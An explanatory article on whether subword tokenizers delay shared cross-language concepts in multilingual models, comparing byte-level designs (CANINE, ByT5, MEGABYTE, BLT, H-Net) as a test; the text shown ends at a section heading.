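# Byte-level language models as a test of whether tokenization limits concept sharing across languages

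## How splitting words into pieces could delay shared concepts

A byte-level language model reads text as bytes, the numbers from 0 to 255 that computers use to store it. Most language models instead read larger units, such as common words and fragments of words, from a list fixed before training. Researchers have found representations inside multilingual models that respond to the same meaning in different languages. But the fixed list splits words into more pieces in some languages than in others, and words split into many pieces seem to reach the shared representations later in the network. Byte-level models have no such list, so researchers can use them to test whether the list causes the delay.

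### From text to tokens

A tokenizer cuts text into units called subword tokens before a model processes it. The list of possible tokens is the vocabulary, which developers often build by byte-pair encoding. This procedure starts with single characters or bytes and repeatedly merges the pair of neighbouring units that occurs most often in a sample of text. It stops when the vocabulary reaches a chosen size, commonly tens of thousands of entries or more. Words that are frequent in the sample end up as single tokens, while rare words stay in pieces, including words from languages with little text in the sample.

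Underneath the characters lies UTF-8, the standard encoding of text. It gives every character between one and four bytes, depending on the script. The word for "water" shows how far languages differ:

| Language | Word | Characters | UTF-8 bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | water | 5 | 5 |
| Russian | вода | 4 | 8 |
| Arabic | ماء | 3 | 6 |
| Hindi | पानी | 4 | 12 |
| Chinese | 水 | 1 | 3 |

Basic Latin letters take one byte each, Cyrillic and Arabic letters two, and the Devanagari characters used for Hindi three. A byte-level model reads these bytes directly. Many subword tokenizers use bytes only when a character has no entry in the vocabulary. In the worst case, the Hindi word पानी ("water") would reach the model as twelve tokens, three for each of its two consonants and two vowel signs, while the English word would almost certainly be one token.

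This splitting into many small units is called fragmentation, and it remains severe in recent models. In *Defragmenting Language Models*, Mehta, Subramani and colleagues (2026) ran the tokenizer of Qwen3, a family of open-weight models from Alibaba, on the same texts in 111 languages. Odia, a language of eastern India with its own script, needed about ten times as many tokens as English for the same content, although the Odia text had a similar number of characters. Hindi needed over four times as many tokens as English. A language's script predicted fragmentation better than the amount of available text did. Hindi has plenty of text, but it was fragmented far more than many languages that have less text and use the Latin alphabet. Qwen3 officially supports Odia and Burmese, yet its tokenizer fragments both much more than Māori and Amharic, which it does not officially support.

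Mehta and colleagues attribute this to the text from which developers build vocabularies. That text leans heavily towards well-resourced languages in the Latin script, and since more than 500 languages use that script, Latin fragments fill most of the vocabulary. A fairer sample would help with this, but it would help less with a second cause, the structure of words. *Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted* (2026) gives the example of a single Arabic word that means "and they will recognize it", which combines a conjunction, a verb root, a subject marker and an object pronoun. The tokenizers of two multilingual models, XLM-R and LLaMA 3.1, cut it into larger and more meaningful pieces than an English-trained tokenizer does, but no vocabulary of practical size could include every such combination whole.

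### Layers and internal representations

The model looks up each token in a table with one row per vocabulary entry and retrieves its embedding, a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers, each with two parts. An attention block brings information to a position from earlier positions in the text, and a feed-forward block transforms the vector at each position separately. Each block adds its output to the existing vector, so the vector at the fifth token, for example, gradually gathers information from the first four. An internal representation is the vector at one position after one layer. The model predicts the next token from the representation after the last layer.

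A language could be at a disadvantage if its words are split into several tokens. If "water" is one token, its row in the embedding table can represent the whole word before the first layer runs. A word split into four tokens has no row of its own, so the model has to combine four vectors. Because attention reaches only backwards in the text, the model can't combine all four before the position of the last token. Layers run in sequence, so if the first few are used to assemble the word, fewer remain for processing its meaning. A representation shared with other languages may then appear in a later layer than it would for a single-token word.

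### Language-specific at both ends, shared in the middle

In the usual description of a multilingual model, early layers are mostly language-specific, middle layers represent meaning in a form that languages share, and late layers become language-specific again as the model prepares output in a particular language. *LinguaMap* (2026) supports this description by comparing a model's vectors for the same exam questions in English and in Spanish, French, Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. The similarity rises sharply in the early layers, holds steady through the middle and declines in the last ones.

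However, the middle layers still carry information about which language a sentence is in. Martins and Dunn (2026), in *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, passed 400,000 sentences from the European Parliament, each in Portuguese, Spanish and French, through Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta with 16 layers. They computed the average vector for each language and checked which average each sentence's vector was closest to. At layer 8, where the three-phase description implies the most mixing, 98 or 99 per cent of sentences were still closest to the average of their own language. Martins and Dunn take this as evidence against a strict division into language-specific and language-neutral layers. Their argument is a good one, but it is weaker against the idea of shared concepts, because a vector of 2,048 numbers can carry the language of a sentence along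 some directions and its content along others.

Results for colour words do not fit easily with the idea of an early phase. In *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (2026), the languages resemble each other most in the embeddings, where average agreement between language pairs ranges from 0.61 to 0.71 out of a maximum of 1. Agreement falls with depth, to 0.56 in the last layer of Llama-8B and 0.30 in that of Gemma-2B. The score measures whether colours that lie close together in one language also lie close together in another. Two languages could therefore score high while using separate directions for their words, so a high score in the embeddings does not show that they share features there. But the score does indicate that some structure of meaning can be in place before any layer has run. Part of the reason may be that colour names are common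 words, which tokenizers are more likely to leave whole.

So the three phases probably describe an average tendency across many words. Individual words can depart from it, and how the tokenizer treats a word may affect whether it does.

### Word assembly

Word assembly, called detokenization in the literature, combines a word's pieces into one representation inside the model. Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, illustrate it with "unhappiness", which a tokenizer might cut into "un", "h" and "appiness". Attention carries information from "un" and "h" to the position of "appiness". Feed-forward blocks at that position then add a vector for the whole word, which comes to dominate the representation. To check that the result stands for the word, Kaplan and colleagues took the vector from the last piece and inserted it into a new prompt that asked the model to repeat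 a word twice. For 77 per cent of the words that the tokenizer had split, a vector from at least one layer was enough for Llama2-7B to write out the complete word. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026) reports a similar process for English in the same model. Attention transmits a signal from the earlier pieces, if necessary by relay from one piece to the next, and the feed-forward block combines it with the vector of the last piece. Long words can be assembled in stages, as in an example from Mehta and colleagues where the pieces "L", "ay" and "la" first yield "Lay" and only some layers later "Layla". Assembly happens mainly in early and middle layers, where representations shared between languages also begin to form.

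### Arabic words under a balanced tokenizer

Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, connected the two processes. They trained their own models so that they could control both the text and the tokenizer. The main four follow the design of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and have 12 layers and about 178 million parameters. They were trained on web text in English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. English made up 20, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of the text, and the other four languages shared the rest equally. Another model was trained without English. The study also included four very small models with 4 layers, trained on simple stories in the same five languages, and the ready-made Llama 3.2 1B for comparison. All the models they trained used one tokenizer with 119,547 entries, built from a sample with the same number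 of tokens from each language, which was meant to remove the usual bias towards English.

To see what the layers compute, they used cross-layer transcoders. A single unit of a language model often responds to many unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. A transcoder is a second network that learns to imitate the feed-forward blocks of the first by means of features, artificial units of which only a few are active at any time and which are often easier to label ("sports", "text in French"). Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, worked out the method at Anthropic. "Cross-layer" means that a feature reads the model's vector at one layer and can contribute to the imitation at that layer and at every later one. If $h_\ell$ is the vector that enters the feed-forward block of layer $\ell$, the feature activations $z_\ell$ and the imitated output $\hat m_{\ell'}$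 of layer $\ell'$ are

$$z_\ell = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\ell}_{enc} h_\ell + b^{\ell}_{enc}), \qquad \hat m_{\ell'} = \sum_{\ell \le \ell'} W^{\ell \to \ell'}_{dec} z_\ell + b^{\ell'}_{dec}.$$

ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The transcoder learns the matrices $W$ and offsets $b$ by reducing both the gap between the imitation and the real output and a penalty for active features. Researchers can use a trained transcoder to draw an attribution graph for a given prompt, a diagram of how strongly each active feature influences later features and the predicted token.

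Harrasse and colleagues also needed to know how multilingual each feature is. For a feature $f$ they counted the text sequences in each language $l$ in which it became active, turned the counts into shares $p_l(f)$ that add up to 1, and took the entropy of those shares:

$$H(f) = -\sum_{l=1}^{5} p_l(f) \log p_l(f).$$

They rescaled the result to run from 0 to 1. A feature that responds only to Arabic scores 0, one that responds equally often to all five languages scores 1, and one that responds equally often to only French and German scores about 0.43.

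The average score for each layer, weighted towards features that are active more often, was low in the early layers, rose sharply in the middle and fell again towards the output. The curve had this shape at every proportion of English, even in the model trained without any, where it peaked at layers 5 and 6. The shared representations therefore cannot depend on English as a go-between. The 4-layer models did not show this rise and fall, perhaps because they are too shallow.

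In layer 0, and to a lesser extent in layers 1 and 2, most features respond to one particular token, and many tokens occur mainly in one language. The low start of the curve, which looks like a language-specific phase, may therefore partly reflect the vocabulary. The published curves use the 100 sequences that activate each feature most strongly. A count over a large general sample gives the same overall shape but higher scores, and the difference is largest in these first layers.

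Even the balanced tokenizer split Arabic words badly. It used 1.97 tokens per Arabic word, compared with 1.53 per English word. On a scale of how well token boundaries match the boundaries between meaningful parts of a word, Arabic scored 0.10 and English 0.42. About 89 per cent of the Arabic fragments carried no meaning of their own, compared with 58 per cent of the English ones. For example, "reading" splits into "read" and "ing", but the Arabic for "the radar" was split into "al-r", "ad" and "ar". Harrasse and colleagues found that Arabic had not received too little of the vocabulary, and concluded that the structure of the language was responsible.

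In the attribution graphs for Arabic prompts, layers 0 to 3 reassembled words from these fragments before higher-level meaning appeared. Where the tokenizer had cut cleanly, the first layer sometimes already linked words with the same meaning across languages. Fragmentation also seemed to weaken later processing. The more a language's words were split, the weaker the connection from its embeddings to the features needed for the answer, with a correlation of −0.82. When asked to complete a prompt with the category that football, cycling and baseball belong to, the model failed only in Arabic. It answered correctly when Harrasse and colleagues amplified the features for naming sports, so the concept was present but not active enough.

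However, Arabic still reached the shared representations at layers 5 and 6, and the study did not find that it got there later than the other languages. The study does give good reason to suspect a delay, since it shows early layers assembling words from pieces and a weaker signal in later layers.

The study has other considerable limits. It covers only five languages, and four layers are a third of a 12-layer model but a small part of a large one. The evidence for reassembly comes from case studies of individual prompts, in which the researchers grouped features into clusters by hand. Ameisen and colleagues also caution that a transcoder may reach the same output as the original model by a different mechanism, and that their graphs show what information attention moves but not why. This gap matters for studying word assembly, which depends on attention. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized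 to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, describes a more specific problem. In a toy model whose true workings are known, the transcoder rewrote a computation of several steps as a sum of single steps. A feature could therefore show up at an earlier layer than the one where the model completes the computation, which is a serious weakness when studying the depth at which something happens.

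### Changing only the vocabulary

Harrasse and colleagues used a single tokenizer throughout, so they could not show what a different one would have changed. Von Rad, Stenetorp and Lu (2026) made that comparison in *Alignment without Transfer*. They trained 16-layer models with about a billion parameters, each on English and one partner language (German, French, Arabic or Chinese), and kept everything fixed except the tokenizer. Every tokenizer had about 64,000 entries, divided among 419, 20, five or two languages. The partner language received a larger share of the entries when the tokenizer covered fewer languages.

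MEXA, an alignment score computed at each layer, is the share of sentences whose true translation is the nearest match in both directions. With the 419-language tokenizer, English and German first reached a score of 0.90 at layer 13. With the other tokenizers, they reached it at layers 12, 11 and 10 as German's share of the vocabulary grew. Nearly all of the improvement was in layers 0 to 8, and alignment in deeper layers was high with every tokenizer. Correct answers to factual questions also became readable from the internal representations at earlier layers.

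This is stronger evidence than the Arabic case studies, because only the tokenizer differed between the models. However, a tokenizer that needs fewer tokens per sentence also lets the model train on more text within the same budget, which improves the model in general. Von Rad and colleagues adjusted for this statistically, and about three quarters of the effect on alignment remained. They trained each configuration only once. Chinese did not fit the pattern. Its alignment fell when the tokenizer went from five languages to two, possibly because a fairly small set of characters already covers most written Chinese. The earlier alignment also did not make English text more useful for learning the partner language.

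### The test

A better vocabulary can thus align languages several layers earlier. All of these models still had a vocabulary, so the experiments don't show what happens without one. If the vocabulary causes the delay, a model without one should form concepts at similar depths in all languages.

A byte-level model receives "water" as five bytes and पानी as twelve, so English loses the advantage of having "water" as a single entry in the embedding table. If concepts in Arabic or Hindi still formed several layers after their English counterparts, the vocabulary could not be the whole cause. The next factors to examine would be the length of the byte sequences, the structure of the words and the amount of training text in each language. Similar depths would support the prediction, but Arabic and Hindi concepts might be forming earlier than they do in a subword model, or English ones might be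 forming later because English words now need assembling too. Comparing the depth for each language with its depth in a subword model of the same size, trained on the same text, would distinguish these two explanations.

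## How CANINE, ByT5, MEGABYTE, the Byte Latent Transformer and H-Net read text

The ideal model for this test would differ from a subword model only in having no subword vocabulary. Existing tokenizer-free models also change other parts of the network, which affects where a word can first have a vector of its own. They do so mainly to reduce compute, because a text has roughly four times as many bytes as subword tokens. Feed-forward blocks run once per position, so their compute grows in proportion to the length of the sequence, and the compute for attention grows with the square of the length.

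The string "cold water" illustrates how these models differ. It has ten characters and, since all are basic Latin, ten bytes. A subword tokenizer would probably split it into two tokens, so each word would have its own vector before the first layer.

### CANINE

In *CANINE* (2021), Clark, Garrette and colleagues at Google presented a model that reads characters, which they designed as a counterpart to multilingual BERT (mBERT), a subword model. Both are encoders, which turn a whole passage into representations for tasks such as finding an answer in it, and do not generate text. Attention in an encoder runs both forwards and backwards, so the model can combine information from the pieces of a word at any of the word's positions, not only at the last one.

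Unicode, the standard list of the world's characters, has room for more than a million entries and had assigned about 144,000 of them when CANINE appeared. A table with a row for each would be a large vocabulary again. CANINE avoids this with hash functions, fixed arithmetic rules that map any number to one of a limited set of rows. It applies eight of them to a character's Unicode number $x_i$. Each rule $\mathcal H_k$ picks a row from its own table $E_k$ of about 16,000 rows ($B$), and the model joins the eight short vectors into one of 768 numbers:

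$$e_i = \bigoplus_{k=1}^{8} E_k\big[\mathcal H_k(x_i) \bmod B\big].$$

Two characters may share a row in one table, but they are very unlikely to share rows in all eight. The training data don't determine which characters have a representation.

"Cold water" therefore enters as ten vectors. One transformer layer lets each character exchange information with others in the same block of 128. A convolution, which computes one vector from several neighbouring ones, then merges every four positions. If the string starts at the beginning of a group, the result is one vector for "cold", one for " wat" and one for "er" plus the next two characters. Twelve deep layers process these merged vectors and account for most of the computation. An input of 2,048 characters becomes 512 positions, the same number as mBERT uses. For tasks that need an answer at each character, CANINE copies every deep vector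 back to its four characters, combines the copies with the first layer's output and runs one more layer.

Clark and colleagues think the first layer composes characters into something more like words, and they speculate that merging also pushes the deep layers towards word-like units. They did not look inside the model to check. When they removed the first layer, scores on two question-answering tasks fell by 1.4 and 2.9 points, which fits their interpretation but does not show what the layer computes. The model merges characters in groups of four, regardless of where words begin and end. "Cold" fills one group here by chance, and one extra character in front would split it across two. The first layer reduces this problem because it can pass information about "er" to the characters of "wat" before the merge.

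CANINE comes in two main versions, which both learn by filling in hidden stretches of text but differ in what they predict. CANINE-C hides stretches between spaces and predicts the missing characters one at a time. CANINE-S hides one subword at a time and predicts which entry of a subword vocabulary is missing. This vocabulary is not used to encode the input and is discarded after training.

CANINE-S is a poor choice for this test because its training encourages representations organised around subwords, the units the test is supposed to remove. Training on subword targets can have a considerable effect. In a simpler character model without the merging step, changing the target from characters to subwords raised the score on one task from 59.5 to 63.8. CANINE-C uses no subword vocabulary, but it still relies on spaces to choose which stretches of text to hide during training, and Thai and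 Chinese do not put spaces between words.

Clark and colleagues retrained mBERT on the same Wikipedia text in 104 languages as CANINE and for the same number of steps, so the two models were trained on roughly the same amount of text. Both models have the same number of deep layers, but CANINE has an additional layer on each side of them. It also has fewer parameters, 127 million against 179 million, because it has no large vocabulary table. If a concept appeared in CANINE's fourth deep layer, the input would already have passed through one layer and a convolution before reaching the deep layers.

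### ByT5

ByT5 has no merging step. Xue, Barua and colleagues (2021) started from mT5, Google's multilingual subword model, and tried to change as little as possible. Both models have an encoder, which reads the input in both directions, and a decoder, which writes the output from left to right. ByT5 replaces mT5's subword vocabulary with a table that has one row for each of the 256 byte values, plus three for special markers.

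"Cold water" occupies ten positions in every layer of ByT5's encoder. The Hindi word पानी occupies twelve, whereas CANINE reads it as four characters. ByT5 has no separate stage that produces a vector for a whole word. If the encoder builds one, it does so in its ordinary layers, and the design does not determine which byte's position will hold it or whether the word stays spread over several. Xue and colleagues suspect that the encoder learns a "soft lexicon", a mapping from spellings to meanings that replaces the missing subword embedding table. They base this on experiments with encoders of different depth, which are covered later in the discussion of word assembly.

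Without the vocabulary, most of the smaller mT5 models' parameters would simply disappear. Xue and colleagues kept the total constant by making the layers wider, and they also moved layers from the decoder to the encoder:

| Size | Total parameters | Share in vocabulary: mT5 | Share in vocabulary: ByT5 | Numbers per vector: mT5 / ByT5 | Encoder and decoder layers: mT5 | Encoder and decoder layers: ByT5 |
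|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 300M | 85% | 0.3% | 512 / 1,472 | 8 + 8 | 12 + 4 |
| Base | 582M | 66% | 0.1% | 768 / 1,536 | 12 + 12 | 18 + 6 |
| Large | 1.23B | 42% | 0.06% | 1,024 / 1,536 | 24 + 24 | 36 + 12 |
| XL | 3.74B | 27% | 0.04% | 2,048 / 2,560 | 24 + 24 | 36 + 12 |
| XXL | 12.9B | 16% | 0.02% | 4,096 / 4,672 | 24 + 24 | 36 + 12 |

The mT5 and ByT5 models of a given size therefore have similar total parameter counts but different capacity in their layers. About 200 million of mT5-Base's parameters are outside the vocabulary table, compared with nearly all of ByT5-Base's 582 million. When the model reads a text, it uses a row of the vocabulary table only where that row's token occurs, but it uses the layers' parameters at every position. If ByT5-Base aligned languages better than mT5-Base, the reason could be its lack of a subword vocabulary or the threefold increase in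 the capacity of its layers. The XXL models allow a cleaner comparison because only 16 per cent of mT5-XXL's parameters are in the vocabulary table.

Depth is harder to compare because ByT5-Base has 18 encoder layers and mT5-Base has 12. If a concept became readable at layer 8 of ByT5-Base's encoder and layer 6 of mT5-Base's, it would appear later in ByT5 by layer count but slightly earlier as a share of the encoder. Xue and colleagues also trained an mT5 with 36 encoder and 12 decoder layers, which would remove this difference, and a smaller ByT5, with 668 million parameters, whose layers are as wide as those of mT5-Large.

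The third difference is that ByT5 trained on about a quarter as much text as mT5. Both models trained for a million steps on sequences of 1,024 positions, but a position holds one byte in ByT5 and 4.1 bytes on average in mT5. The mT5 average varies by language, from 2.5 bytes per token in Maltese to 9.0 in Khmer. If both models drew the same share of their sequences from each language, ByT5 trained on about 40 per cent as much Maltese as mT5 did and about 11 per cent as much Khmer. This is a particular problem for a study of differences between languages, because a concept that appears late in Khmer could reflect a lack of Khmer text.

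ByT5 uses more computation than mT5 on the same text because it runs its layers at every byte. For a sequence with the same number of positions, it needs about 1.2 times as many operations, and ByT5's sequence contains much less text. The training tasks also differ slightly. On average, ByT5 fills gaps of 20 bytes, while mT5 fills gaps of three tokens, or about 12 bytes.

### MEGABYTE

Running a large network at every byte takes a lot of computation for long texts. Meta's *MEGABYTE* (Yu, Simig and colleagues, 2023) runs most of the network less often by grouping bytes into patches of a fixed length. An embedder prepares each patch, a large global model processes one patch at a time, and a small local model predicts the individual bytes. Unlike CANINE, MEGABYTE generates text, so it attends only to earlier text.

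The language experiments used patches of eight bytes, but this example uses four to make it easier to follow. "Cold water" again becomes "cold", " wat" and "er" plus two more bytes. The embedder looks up a vector for each byte and joins the four vectors end to end, without further processing. The global model treats the resulting long vector as a single position. Its output after "cold" goes to the local model, which predicts " wat" one byte at a time.

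The first global layer can thus respond to "cold" as a unit. But in the phrase "in cold water", the patches are "in c", "old ", "wate" and "r" plus what follows. The word is now split across two patches and starts at a different offset within the patch, so attention has to combine the pieces. Yu and colleagues point out that the model may have to relearn the meaning of a word at each offset. They tried adding convolutions that give bytes the same representation wherever they fall in a patch, but bits per byte, the prediction loss divided by the number of bytes, stayed at 0.687 on scientific papers. The offsets therefore seem to do little harm to prediction, at least on that kind of text. They could still mean that a word gets a stable representation a few layers later, since a large model can predict well despite that delay.

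Patches save money because the global model runs only once for every $P$ bytes. For a text of $T$ bytes, a global model with $m_g$ parameters and a local model with $m_l$, processing the text takes approximately

$$2T\left(\frac{m_g}{P} + m_l\right)$$

arithmetic operations. In the main language experiments the global model had 758 million parameters, the local model 262 million, and $P$ was 8. The cost per byte is then similar to that of an ordinary model with 758/8 + 262, or about 357, million parameters. Yu and colleagues compared it with an ordinary byte-level transformer of 320 million parameters that they trained on the same 80 billion bytes.

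This comparison holds computation and text constant, but MEGABYTE has about three times as many parameters and processes longer stretches of text at once. For subword models, Yu and colleagues relied mostly on published results, and they caution that differences in computation and tuning may confound the comparison. The texts were largely English books and web stories, scientific papers and computer code, so the experiments do not directly test multilingual representations. The design is still useful for the argument because its boundaries do not depend on training data and so cannot favour English words, although they cut through the words of every language.

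### The Byte Latent Transformer

One improvement is to start patches where words start. SpaceByte (Slagle, 2024) starts one after each space or similar character, which works for English but not for languages written without spaces between words. The Byte Latent Transformer (BLT), also from Meta, uses a more general rule and starts a patch where the next byte is hard to predict (Pagnoni, Pasunuru et al., 2024).

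A separate small language model makes these predictions. In most of the experiments it has 100 million parameters and 14 layers, and it learns from the same kind of text as the main model. At each position $t$ it gives every byte value $v$ a probability $p(v)$, based on the bytes before it. The entropy of these probabilities measures its uncertainty:

$$H(x_t) = -\sum_{v=0}^{255} p(v)\,\log_2 p(v).$$

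The minus sign follows *KazByte* (2026), a project that adapts language models to Kazakh; the original paper omits it, evidently by mistake. Entropy is zero when the small model is certain. It is 3.32 bits when ten bytes are equally likely, as with a random digit, and 8 bits when all 256 are. Pagnoni and colleagues tried two rules for starting a new patch:

$$H(x_t) > \theta_g \qquad \text{or} \qquad H(x_t) - H(x_{t-1}) > \theta_r.$$

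The first uses a global threshold. The second is relative and responds to a sudden rise in uncertainty, even if the level stays moderate.

In "cold water", entropy would probably be high at "c", fall over the next letters and rise again at "w", since many words can follow "cold". The patches would then resemble words, but a patch can also be smaller than a word or contain several. In one of Pagnoni and colleagues' examples, a sentence about *Game of Thrones*, the name "George R.R. Martin" splits into "G" and everything after it, because the small model can predict the rest of the name once it has read "Ge".

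Before forming patches, BLT gives each byte some information about its neighbours. It takes the last three bytes up to that position, the last four and so on up to eight. These sequences are called n-grams. A hash function assigns each n-gram $g_{i,n}$ to a row in a table for its length, and BLT adds these rows to the vector $x_i$ of the byte itself:

$$e_i = x_i + \sum_{n=3}^{8} E_n^{hash}\big(\mathrm{Hash}(g_{i,n})\big).$$

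It then divides the sum by seven, the number of n-gram lengths plus one. At the last letter of "water", the five-byte n-gram is "water", so BLT looks up a row for the whole word before any layer has run, much as a subword model does. Other strings can share that row, and no procedure selected "water" for inclusion, but training can still make the row useful for a common word. An earlier version was even closer to a vocabulary, with tables for the 100,000 most frequent n-grams of each length.

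This lookup works better for some languages than others. The words for "water" in Russian, Arabic and Chinese have at most eight bytes, so a single n-gram can cover each one. पानी is longer, and the largest n-gram covers only its last two characters and part of the one before, so BLT has to combine several pieces to represent the word. Short words in compact scripts therefore still have an advantage, even though BLT has no vocabulary. The effect of this advantage on the depth of concepts is unknown.

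The tables seem to do work that layers would otherwise do. Pagnoni and colleagues tried different ways of dividing ten local layers between the part that reads bytes and the part that writes them. Without the tables, five reading layers gave better predictions than one, at 0.843 bits per byte against 0.850. With the tables, a single reading layer gave the best result, 0.822.

The local encoder reads the bytes. Its attention covers a window of preceding bytes and can cross the borders between patches. Cross-attention then builds a vector for each patch, starting from the largest values among the patch's bytes and refining them with attention restricted to those bytes. The global transformer processes the resulting patch vectors. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the global transformer has 32 layers, the local encoder has one and the local decoder has six. Cross-attention in the decoder runs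 the other way, carrying information from patches back to bytes.

A word may therefore get a single vector at the n-gram lookup, when its patch is formed, or only after the global layers have combined several patches, and this can change from one occurrence to the next. When a phrase appears repeatedly in a prompt, the small model becomes better at predicting it, so the later occurrences end up in much longer patches. Pagnoni and colleagues reduced this effect in their largest run by restarting the small model's context at each new line and using the relative threshold.

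The threshold also controls the number of patches. According to *Easy to anticipate, hard to compute* (2026), BLT-1B by default starts a patch at 26 per cent of bytes, or about one in every four. A threshold of about 3.3 bits reduces this to 10 per cent. Researchers can therefore change patch size after training, which is convenient for experiments, but a finding about the depth of a concept would hold only for the setting they used.

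BLT comes closer than ByT5 to a fair comparison with a subword model. In one set of experiments, Pagnoni and colleagues paired each subword model with a BLT model trained on the same data, whose global transformer had the same size and architecture. In their main 8-billion-parameter comparison with Llama 3, Meta's subword model, patches and tokens both averaged roughly 4.5 bytes. BLT still has additional local layers, a separate entropy model and the n-gram tables. A single table, with 500,000 rows of 1,280 numbers, has 640 million parameters, while the published size of the local encoder is 20 million. Counting only the parameters in layers would miss most of this capacity for storing words.

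The design has no fixed list of units, but where units begin still depends on training data. A small model trained mainly on English would be less certain about other languages and might cut them more finely. Pagnoni and colleagues note that when the small model uses only a few preceding bytes, its decisions can be stored in a lookup table. *When the next byte's type is fixed* (2026) found unused code for such a table in the BLT release. Like a vocabulary, the table is fixed and learned from text, but it specifies only where to cut.

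### H-Net

BLT trains its entropy model separately, so the main model doesn't influence the boundaries. Pagnoni and colleagues suggested learning both together as future work. Hwang, Wang and Gu (2025) did this with H-Net in *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling*, where they call the patches chunks.

H-Net has an encoder that reads bytes, a main network that processes chunks and a decoder that returns to bytes. The encoder consists of four Mamba-2 layers. These carry a running summary of fixed size from one byte to the next, whereas attention looks back at each earlier position separately. A routing module then compares the encoder's output $\hat x_t$ at each byte with the output at the byte before. It multiplies them by two learned matrices, $W_q$ and $W_k$, and calculates a boundary score from the angle between the results:

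$$p_t = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{(W_q \hat x_t)^\top (W_k \hat x_{t-1})}{\lVert W_q \hat x_t \rVert \, \lVert W_k \hat x_{t-1} \rVert}\right).$$

The score is 0 if the two vectors point in the same direction, 0.5 if they are at right angles and 1 if they are opposite. H-Net places a boundary wherever the score is at least 0.5. The idea is that neighbouring bytes within a unit should have similar representations, so a sharp change suggests a new unit.

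Only the vectors at boundaries go on to the main network. The encoder processes bytes from left to right, so a vector can summarise the bytes before it but not those after it. If H-Net places its boundaries at spaces, the vector at the space after "cold" represents "cold ", and "water" reaches the main network only at the next space or punctuation mark. The encoder therefore has to combine the bytes of each word within its four layers. In BLT, by contrast, a patch's vector combines all the bytes in the patch.

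Learning the boundaries is difficult because each decision is a yes or a no. Training works by making small adjustments that reduce the loss, and a small adjustment to a score usually leaves the decision unchanged. H-Net gets round this by blending the output of the main network for each chunk, $\hat z_t$, with the blended output for earlier chunks, according to the boundary score $P_t$:

$$\bar z_t = P_t \hat z_t + (1 - P_t)\,\bar z_{t-1}.$$

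The lower the model's confidence score for a boundary, the more it blends that chunk with what came before. With this blending, a small change in the score slightly changes the prediction, so training can adjust the boundaries together with the rest of the network. When Hwang and colleagues removed the blending, the number of chunks fluctuated severely and predictions got worse.

The model could still make every byte a chunk, or almost none. A second loss discourages both:

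$$\mathcal L_{ratio} = \frac{N}{N-1}\Big((N-1)FG + (1-F)(1-G)\Big),$$

where $F$ is the share of positions that the model selects, $G$ is the average boundary score and $N$ is the desired number of bytes per chunk. It guides both $F$ and $G$ towards $1/N$. Within that limit, H-Net places boundaries wherever they help it predict the next byte. With a target of six bytes, the English models produced chunks of 4.7 to 4.8 bytes, close to the 4.6 bytes per token of GPT-2's tokenizer.

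Hwang and colleagues found that these boundaries fell mostly at spaces. A version with two rounds of chunking also joined words, as in "the backbone" and "such as". *SOMBRERO* (2026), however, reports that in English and German H-Net tends to place boundaries at the first letter of a word, so in "cold water" the vector for "cold" would also contain the "w" of "water". *Adaptive Targeted Dynamic Chunking for Tokenization-Free Hierarchical Model* (2026) gives an example in which an H-Net with 1.3 billion parameters split "checking" into "ch" and "ecking" and divided "model" over three chunks. These observations come from inspecting a few sentences, and the models may differ in training, so they do not establish how often each pattern occurs, but they do show that a chunk cannot be assumed to be a word.

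One of the H-Nets is unusually well matched to its subword counterpart. Both have 1.3 billion parameters and 24 transformer layers of the same width, and they were trained on the same text with about the same amount of computation. H-Net also has four Mamba-2 layers before the transformer layers and four after them. Hwang and colleagues found that Mamba layers in the encoder and decoder also improved an H-Net that used GPT-2's subword tokens, so some of H-Net's advantage may come from these layers rather than from the absence of a vocabulary.

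Two kinds of control can isolate the effect of chunk boundaries. Hwang and colleagues trained an H-Net that starts chunks at spaces but is otherwise built the same way. *Scratchpad Patching* (2026) implements four ways of setting boundaries on one shared network: fixed patches, spaces, entropy and H-Net's learned boundaries. However, the main H-Net models were trained only on English text and the Chinese one was trained separately, so even a good match in architecture is of little use for comparing concepts across languages.

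### Choosing a model for the test

ByT5 and CANINE were trained on about a hundred languages, and their boundaries, where they have any, do not depend on training data. If concepts in Arabic formed late in ByT5, neither a vocabulary nor a learned rule for dividing text could be the cause. But ByT5 also differs from mT5 in depth, width and amount of training text, and any of these might explain the delay. BLT and H-Net are easier to match with a subword model, but late concepts in Arabic could then result from boundaries that suit the dominant language of the training text, which is close to the original complaint about tokenizers.

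Researchers have since proposed other boundary rules and ways to convert trained subword models such as Bolmo, which keep more of the original network. Among the five designs here, the main differences are these:

| Model | Input unit | What sets the boundaries | Do boundaries depend on training data? | What the deep layers receive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subword model | Token | Tokenizer | Yes, through the vocabulary | One vector per token |
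| CANINE | Character | Fixed rule, every four characters | No, though CANINE-S learns to predict subwords | One vector per four characters, after a local layer |
| ByT5 | Byte | No grouping | No | One vector per byte |
| MEGABYTE | Byte | Fixed rule, every eight bytes in the language experiments | No | The vectors of a patch's bytes, end to end |
| BLT | Byte, with n-grams of three to eight bytes | Entropy from a separate small model | Yes, through the small model | One vector per patch, pooled from its bytes |
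| H-Net | Byte | Routing module inside the model | Yes, through training of the whole model | The encoder's vector at each boundary |

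## Four views of what removing the vocabulary changes

Researchers disagree about how much removing the vocabulary helps a multilingual model. Some think the vocabulary causes the unevenness between languages. Others expect it to reappear in the bytes, or attribute it to script and training data, and a few doubt that splitting words finely does much harm. Most of them write about cost, fairness or the quality of predictions and hardly mention the layer at which a concept forms. Their arguments still have implications for that layer, but the predictions about it are inferences from their positions, not claims they have made.

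### The vocabulary is the cause

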